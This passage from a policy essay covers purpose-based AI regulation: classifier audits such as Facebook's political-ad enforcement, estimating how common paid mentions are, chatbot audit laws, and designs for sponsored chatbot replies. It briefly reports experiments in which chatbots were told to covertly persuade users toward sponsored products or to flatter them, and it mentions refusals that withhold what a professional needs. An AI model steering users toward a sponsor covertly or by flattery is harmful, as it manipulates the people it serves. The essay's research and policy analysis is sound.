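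The authority must also establish motive in one situation, because Article 80 provides for fines if the provider misclassified the system in order to avoid the high-risk requirements. The FTC made a similar exception for emails that a sender deliberately designs to look noncommercial. Both have the same drawback, which is that motive is hard to prove. A provider with that motive is unlikely to state it in its assessment, so the authority would probably need internal messages to prove it.

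An evaluation of the dedicated CV-ranking tool should be quick. Ranking applicants almost certainly counts as profiling, which rules out the exemption for minor tasks, so the authority only has to establish that the tool is for recruitment. The general assistant is more likely to escape these checks. Its provider would probably argue that hiring was never an intended purpose, rather than claim the exemption, and so would have no exemption to document and nothing to register. The database would have the same gap as New York's published audits, because an assistant's absence could mean either that the Act's high-risk rules don't cover it or that the provider has wrongly concluded that its marketing doesn't make hiring an intended purpose.

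An authority can still investigate such a provider under its general powers to supervise products on the market, starting with the terms of service and the advertising. For an assistant whose provider also developed the underlying model, the Act gives this job to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments expanded the office's enforcement role. This should help, since one office can compare the few large assistants. Nobody knows yet how well these checks work, because the rules for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027.

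### The audit of Facebook's political ads

Outside researchers have audited one large purpose-based system, Facebook's political ad policy, in detail and without the company's help. Facebook required advertisers to declare ads "about social issues, elections or politics", confirm their identity and state who had paid. Its software looked for undeclared ads. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the software was right. The data are from 2020 and 2021, so the error rates are weak evidence of what a current classifier could do. The design is still instructive because the researchers had to find ads that Facebook had missed.

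Facebook's public Ad Library had a search tool for researchers, but it returned only ads that Facebook already knew were political, so it was useless for this purpose. The library's website listed every running ad, but non-political ads disappeared as soon as they ended. Le Pochat and colleagues therefore collected each advertiser's ads from the website between July 2020 and February 2021, aiming to check each advertiser again every 24 hours. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers, each of which had run at least one political ad.

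They used a different method to find each type of error. To find false positives, they read a sample of flagged ads from US advertisers and judged that 55% weren't political. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas Ford dealer's ad inviting people to look at its new models.

The researchers found false negatives by looking at who ran each ad. Facebook's policy treated every ad by a candidate, party or similar body as political, whatever its content. The researchers identified the clearly political advertisers, about 39% of the advertisers in Facebook's reports, and counted every ad from them that nobody had declared or flagged. They could do this for more than 100,000 ads without judging each ad's purpose.

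The researchers estimated that Facebook's software correctly flagged 32,487 undeclared political ads within 14 days, wrongly flagged 40,191 ads and missed 116,963, for a precision of 45% and a recall of 22%. Recall may have been lower, because the researchers didn't count ads missed from less obviously political advertisers. The split between right and wrong flags is also uncertain, because they assumed that 55% of flags were wrong worldwide, as in the US.

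These figures can make Facebook's policy look less effective than it was. They exclude ads that advertisers declared voluntarily, which were the great majority, and ads that Facebook stopped before they ran, which never became public. Ads that Facebook caught after they started running made up 1.7% of its political ads. Among clearly political advertisers in the United States, 0.85% of ads went undetected. In some other countries, the rate was up to 53 times higher.

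Honest advertisers classified most of the ads themselves, and the software performed badly on the rest. Catching a violation also had little visible effect on the advertiser. The worst offenders kept running undeclared political ads for long periods, even during Facebook's temporary ban on all political ads in the United States after the 2020 election.

Le Pochat and colleagues also describe an earlier audit in which Matias and colleagues submitted 238 ads of their own, much like test prompts, to see which the platforms would wrongly block. Facebook blocked ten and Google none. Because the researchers had written the ads, they didn't have to guess their purpose, but a test like this can't show how many real political ads get through.

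In 2025 Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU, where a new regulation on the transparency of such ads began to apply that October. The regulation covers messages from political actors and any message "liable and designed to influence" a vote or a law. Google announced its decision in November 2024, saying the definition was so broad that it would be difficult to identify such ads reliably at scale. Meta announced its decision in July 2025 and called the requirements unworkable.

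Withdrawing spared the companies the labelling and record-keeping, but they still have to classify ads, because they can't refuse a political ad without recognising it. False positives also do more harm than before. A charity whose appeal about river pollution was classed as a social issue ad could previously declare it and run it, but now can't run it at all. Outside audits have become harder too. Le Pochat and colleagues found the advertisers they studied through Facebook's reports of declared political ads, and no such list exists where political ads can't be declared.

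### What a weak classifier can still measure

A classifier with Facebook's precision would be a poor basis for punishing individual advertisers. But as the previous section's million-reply example showed, an auditor who knows a classifier's error rates can estimate how common a category is by correcting the share of items it flags. The correction uses the classifier's recall and its specificity, the share of unregulated items it doesn't flag.

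If the true rate is p, the classifier correctly flags recall × p of all items and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Together these make up the flagged rate, which the auditor can observe. Solving for p gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In that example, the recall was 95%, the specificity 98% and the flagged rate 2.93%, which gives a true rate of 1%.

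The estimate is accurate only if the assumed error rates hold for the replies being audited. For a rare category, specificity matters far more than recall. With the same flagged rate, a recall of 85% would barely change the estimate, to 1.1%. But if the specificity were 98.5%, the true rate would be 1.5%, and if it were 97.5%, the true rate would be about 0.5%. An error of half a percentage point in specificity, in either direction, therefore changes the estimate by about half. At a specificity of 97%, the formula gives a negative number, so the auditor would at least know that something is wrong.

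An auditor therefore can't apply the error rates from a published test to a company's logs. Even with the same software, the share of undetected ads in the Facebook figures differed up to fiftyfold between countries. The auditor has to measure the error rates on a random sample of the replies under audit. To estimate a specificity of about 98% to within half a point, people would have to label roughly 3,000 unregulated replies, and a more precise estimate would take many more.

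The auditor can estimate a minimum for the share of regulated replies with less work by having people check 1,000 randomly chosen flagged replies. At two minutes each, this takes one person about 33 hours. In the example, about 324 would belong in the category. Since the classifier flags 2.93% of replies and about 32% of its flags are right, at least 0.95% of all replies are regulated, give or take a tenth of a percentage point. Any regulated replies that the classifier missed would raise the figure. If a company had told a regulator that paid mentions appeared in one reply in a thousand, the auditor could show that this was false without knowing the classifier's recall.

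A weak classifier is also useful for comparisons. Suppose the flagged rate rises from 2.93% to 3.86% in the month after a supplement maker signs a contract. If the error rates haven't changed, the true rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. The auditor can't tell which replies the contract caused, but a regulator that has the contract may not need to identify them.

Without the payment records, though, all these estimates count replies that look like paid mentions, not replies that somebody paid for.

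### Chatbot audits under new state laws

California made independent audits compulsory for some chatbots when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). It covers companion chatbots, which it identifies by the capability test from the state's 2025 law, so a company can't avoid the audit just by saying its product is for something else.

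*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines a child safety audit as an independent assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that a company needs in order to comply. The auditor reports whether the company has set up suitable policies and followed them, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. Companies' main safety duties start in July 2027.

Some of those duties depend on purpose. A company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child, unless the product is designed for that and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The company must also label advertising to children and may not use personal information from their conversations to target ads. The law's limits on advertising during a chat don't apply to product recommendations that the user explicitly requests.

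If a sleepless 16-year-old asks which supplement to buy, the answer therefore falls within that exception, but a brand the chatbot volunteers in a comforting reply does not. An auditor can check in the log whether the teenager asked, but needs the company's contracts to tell whether an unrequested mention was advertising. The auditor would need test prompts or a sample of conversations to find out whether the chatbot attempts treatment. An auditor who checked only the company's written policies could truthfully certify that it has a rule against treating children and trains its staff on that rule, even if the model was still planning children's therapy.

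The public will see little of the audit results, because the state's attorney general can request a report only for cause and the report then stays confidential. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly would require chatbot operators to get an independent audit at least every two years and publish a summary. Published summaries would let outsiders compare companies, but New York's experience suggests that someone also has to look for companies that don't publish.

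California has also begun to regulate AI auditors. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed two more bills in September, one on how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law and one creating a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Independence matters more when auditors judge purpose than in most other checks. Different auditors will calculate the same bias ratio from the same data, but an auditor who wants to keep a client can nearly always find an innocent purpose consistent with the log.

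## Rules that settle doubtful cases without finding the purpose

Even a good classifier and a careful audit will leave some replies whose purpose nobody can establish. Lawmakers can plan for these cases in four main ways: presume a purpose until someone disproves it, require companies to separate different purposes, impose the same duties on every output, or attach duties to facts that are easier to check than purpose. Each design will still produce mistakes, but they differ in who bears the consequences.

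### Presuming the stricter tier

A presumption puts doubtful cases in one tier unless somebody proves that they belong in the other. For example, a state could treat every brand name in a chatbot's reply as a paid mention unless the company shows from its accounts that nobody paid. The company has the evidence, and this presumption gives it a reason to produce it. Under the opposite presumption, a company with a secret contract could win by saying nothing. The European Commission's draft guidelines take a similar approach to assistants that providers present as suitable for almost anything.

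Whether the stricter presumption is worth having depends on how likely each kind of mistake is and how much it costs. Let p be the probability that a reply belongs in the stricter tier, F the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a miss. Putting the reply in the stricter tier has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and putting it in the looser tier has an expected cost of p × M. The stricter tier is therefore the cheaper choice when

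p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%.

A classifier that is too weak to prove a violation can still be good enough to decide where a presumption applies. In the earlier example of a million replies, only 32% of the flagged replies belonged in the regulated category, which is too few to justify penalties but well above a 10% threshold. Suppose the stricter tier only requires a label, and that a wrong label does one unit of harm while a missed paid mention does nine. Labelling 100 flagged replies would then do 68 units of harm through wrong labels, while leaving them unlabelled would do 288 through 32 missed paid mentions. The unflagged replies can stay in the looser tier, since only about one in 1,900 of them is regulated.

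Honest companies bear most of the burden, because they have to label unpaid advice or keep records to show that it was unpaid. The calculation is weak because nobody has measured how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so the result depends largely on the ratio someone chooses. If a miss is only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 33% and the same flagged replies fall just below it. The harm from errors also changes as the labels are used. If two-thirds of all "Sponsored" labels are on unpaid advice, people will learn to ignore them, including the correct ones.

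### Why speech law often presumes the opposite

When the US Supreme Court gave Wisconsin Right to Life the benefit of the doubt in 2007, it in effect treated wrongly restricting an ad as far worse than wrongly allowing one. If wrongly restricting an ad is nine times as bad, an ad should be restricted only when the probability that it is a campaign ad exceeds 90%. There are good reasons for such a ratio in politics. A group that can't run its ad before an election doesn't get another chance, and others may keep quiet to avoid the same trouble. The officials who enforce the rule may also benefit from the silence. If a campaign ad is wrongly allowed as an issue ad, the other side can at least answer it.

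These reasons are much weaker for a label on a product mention than for a ban, because the company can still recommend a labeled product. A state could therefore reasonably presume that a doubtful reply is commercial if the reply would be labeled, and that it is not commercial if the reply would be deleted. But a US court might strike down even the label requirement. The presumption would cover some unpaid advice that has full First Amendment protection, and in *Riley* the Supreme Court refused to let a state force a disclosure into protected speech.

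### Keeping advertisements out of the answer

A separation rule bars companies from creating the mixture. The Supreme Court noted in *Fox* that a seller could keep the two kinds of speech apart, and a separation rule requires sellers to do so. A regulator can then check where the advertisements are and what information passes between the systems, without deciding what a sentence is for. The company bears most of the cost, because it gives up the placement that is likely to sell the most.

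OpenAI has adopted such a rule voluntarily and on a large scale. In October 2026, it announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that ads would be available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. OpenAI says it shows ads only to users on its free and cheapest plans, shows none to users it identifies as under 18, and places none near personal health, mental health or politics.

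The separation is meant to keep ads from affecting answers, but the ad system still reads the current conversation to choose an ad, and may also use past chats if the user allows personalised ads. Users can make an exception by selecting "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, which shows the ad to the model. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence the answers that follow. But in the test with physician-written cases described earlier, a clearly labelled drug ad changed what models recommended.

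In September 2026 OpenAI began testing a newer ad format, Sponsored Agents, which lets a user who clicks an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the business. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise that this labelled conversation is "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers". The label makes the purpose of the whole conversation clear, which helps regulators, but the business gets many turns to persuade the user.

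Google's tests separate ads from unpaid content less clearly. *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) describes one format that looks like an ordinary AI response with a "Sponsored" label above it. *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* (Schwartz, 2026) describes another that appears to mix paid and unpaid products under a line that can read "Sponsored" and "All products". Schwartz, a search marketing specialist, could not tell from screenshots whether the products under "All products" were ads. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google has promised clear labels as it extends ads to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions.

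Other companies avoid the problem by not selling ads. Anthropic keeps them out of Claude, and the AI search company Perplexity was phasing out its ads because of concerns about trust, according to *The Era of Ad-Supported AI* (2026).

### What disclosure law requires

The US Federal Trade Commission's 2015 policy on disguised advertising would probably cover a paid mention that users mistake for independent advice. In its newest proposal on chatbots, from July 2026, the commission said that companies whose chatbots produce answers reflecting "ideological objectives" may break the law against unfair or deceptive practices (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explains that the legal risk comes from changing a model's outputs without clearly telling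 users. By the same reasoning, hiding a commercial change from users could presumably be deceptive too.

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the trader makes the payment clear, and it bans search results that hide paid placements. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark each ad and identify the advertiser. Legislators wrote these rules before chatbots carried ads, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's reply is editorial content, a search result or neither.

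The most specific rule is in Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), which requires mental health chatbots to label any advertisement for a specific product and disclose any sponsorship or agreement behind it. It also forbids the supplier from using what a user types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it. A chatbot that suggested a sponsored supplement because the user complained of poor sleep would break this rule even if it labeled the ad correctly. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation.

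### Whether people notice labels, and whether it helps

The best evidence on labels comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,012 people. Participants chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
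|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are consistent with a drop of about 12 points or with no effect. The accuracy figures may understate how many people saw the labels, because participants who reported no bias scored zero, and some of them may not have considered open sponsorship a sign of bias.

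The instruction to persuade mattered most. Putting sponsored books first in the chat made no significant difference compared with the search page. The results are therefore more worrying for formats in which a model writes or delivers the sales pitch under a "Sponsored" label. They are not strong evidence against a separate ad below an answer, as in ChatGPT. A separation rule would do more good by forbidding companies to instruct the answering model to favour a sponsor than by regulating the size of the label.

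*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a more encouraging experiment, in which telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent before a conversation about public policy reduced the chatbot's influence. Of those who saw this disclosure, 79.1% recalled it afterwards. Recall is an unreliable measure, however, since 29.5% of the participants who saw no label remembered seeing one that identified the chatbot as AI. People may also be more careful about their political views than about a free book.

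People can notice a warning and still be swayed by what it warns about. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people talked to a chatbot about a personal dispute, and the chatbot was instructed to take their side. Warnings about its flattery changed what participants thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

Users can sometimes undo the steering themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short additions to users' prompts on models instructed to favour a sponsor. The most effective addition cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But someone anxious at two in the morning is unlikely to ask for a comparison table.

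### Judging the answer instead of the user's intent

Minimum duties apply to every output, so nobody has to classify it first. The EU AI Act already imposes one by requiring chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. The most developed example is technical. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the safety training of its models for GPT-5.

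OpenAI previously trained models to decide whether a request was harmful and then either answer it fully or refuse, so the result depended on wording. For example, the older model o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

Safe-completion training gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a general overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The rewards are 0.2 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. A refusal can also earn a reward if it gives a reason and offers useful alternatives. For questions about wrongdoing, an answer is unsafe if it would meaningfully help someone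 do harm. For example, a broad account of how car thieves work is acceptable, but targeted, practical instructions are not.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of their training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. They used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and generated four answers to each. With the new method, answers were safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on openly malicious ones. The remaining failures were less severe, and the models were more helpful. The controlled comparison of the smaller models is better evidence, since o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways, but OpenAI ran both tests on its own models.

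Even after the change, the researchers sorted prompts by intent (benign, dual-use or malicious) to report their results, and they admitted that intent can be "relatively subjective". Refusals also remain in later work. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on answers that are both safe and informative, but its own method doesn't change which requests a model refuses. It adds explanations and alternatives to the refusals.

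Much of the burden of this design falls on honest experts. GPT-5 withheld the figures for the pyrotechnic charge and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers, which would frustrate a licensed professional who needed the numbers. Judging answers one at a time also misses harm that appears only across many of them. An assistant could consistently rank women's CVs lower while each ranking looked reasonable, and a paid preference for one brand can be just as hard to see in any one reply.

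### Triggers that an official can check

A rule can also apply whenever a product has a certain feature, capability, audience or number of users. California's SB 243 depends on whether a product can meet social needs. Bills in Utah and Nebraska, which Gluck and Fryc classify as based on risk and scale, combine tests for human-like responses, likely use by minors and at least a million monthly users. An official can check the number of users in the company's records, but deciding whether minors are likely to use the product still requires some judgement.

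It is easy to prove that a product has passed a user threshold, but the threshold can cover the wrong products. It could cover a homework tutor with 1.2 million users, whose maker would pay to meet duties the product hardly needs, and miss a companion app with 900,000, whose users would go without protection. A company near the threshold might also split its product in two to stay below it, much as a website can move material elsewhere to stay below Texas's one-third limit. Definitions based on simulating conversation don't have this gap, but Gluck and Fryc note that the broadest could include old customer service tools that follow a script.

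Wang and colleagues' objection to rules based on a model's technical properties is strong against rules based on computing power, but weaker against rules based on facts closer to the harm. For advertising, the obvious trigger is payment. A rule could require a label on every reply that names a product whose maker pays the chatbot company. Payment is also evidence of purpose, but the regulator wouldn't have to infer purpose to apply the rule. The rule would catch some mentions that the model would have made anyway, which seems a minor drawback. Evasion is a bigger concern, since a sponsor can pay for something else, as Usana allegedly did with a speaking tour. The rule would therefore have to count any benefit, not only fees for mentions.

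### The sponsored sleep answer under each design

The four designs treat the paid version of the reply to the sleepless user quite differently.

| Design | What someone has to prove | What happens to the reply | Who pays for most mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter presumption | The company must show that nobody paid | It gets a label, because the company can't show this | Honest companies with poor records |
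| Separation | The answer contained paid promotion | The supplement moves to a labelled ad outside the answer, or disappears | The company, in lost sales |
| Minimum duties | The answer was unsafe or misleading | It can stay as it is if the supplement is safe and the claims are true | Users steered to a safe but poor product |
| Payment as trigger | The maker paid and the reply names the product | It gets a label | Companies whose model would have named the product anyway |

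Separation gives the user the best result, because it keeps the comfort and the exercise without letting the sales pitch benefit from their warmth. Enforcing it still requires the payment records. A duty to keep those records, with a presumption against companies that fail to produce them, would make the rule much easier to enforce. Minimum duties are a useful addition because they cover risks that exist whether or not anybody paid, such as a supplement that reacts badly with the user's medicine.

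Utah's law is stricter than any of these, but it applies only to chatbots that resemble a therapist. The supplier must also present the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person must be likely to see it that way. A general assistant probably falls outside the law.

### When purpose is still worth finding

Replacing every purpose-based rule with a uniform one would be a mistake, because harmless and dangerous uses would then carry the same duties. Bias tests and record-keeping are reasonable when a personnel department ranks CVs, but excessive when a careers class does it. A uniform rule would either burden the teacher or leave job applicants unprotected.

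Purpose can also justify more caution than the output alone would. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse a user who says they want to blow up a building, even if the information is general enough to give anyone else. Context can also justify less caution. Utah Code limits advertising by mental health chatbots but lets them recommend a specific licensed professional, since sending someone to a therapist is often the most useful thing a chatbot can do.

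A rule can use purpose where the evidence is clear and a default where it isn't. If a recruiter writes that the CVs are for a vacancy, or a firm connects an assistant to its applications database, the duties for hiring can apply. If the request says only "compare these CVs", the provider could ask what the ranking is for and keep a record of the answer. A recruiter could lie, but an investigator could later compare the false statement with the firm's hiring records.
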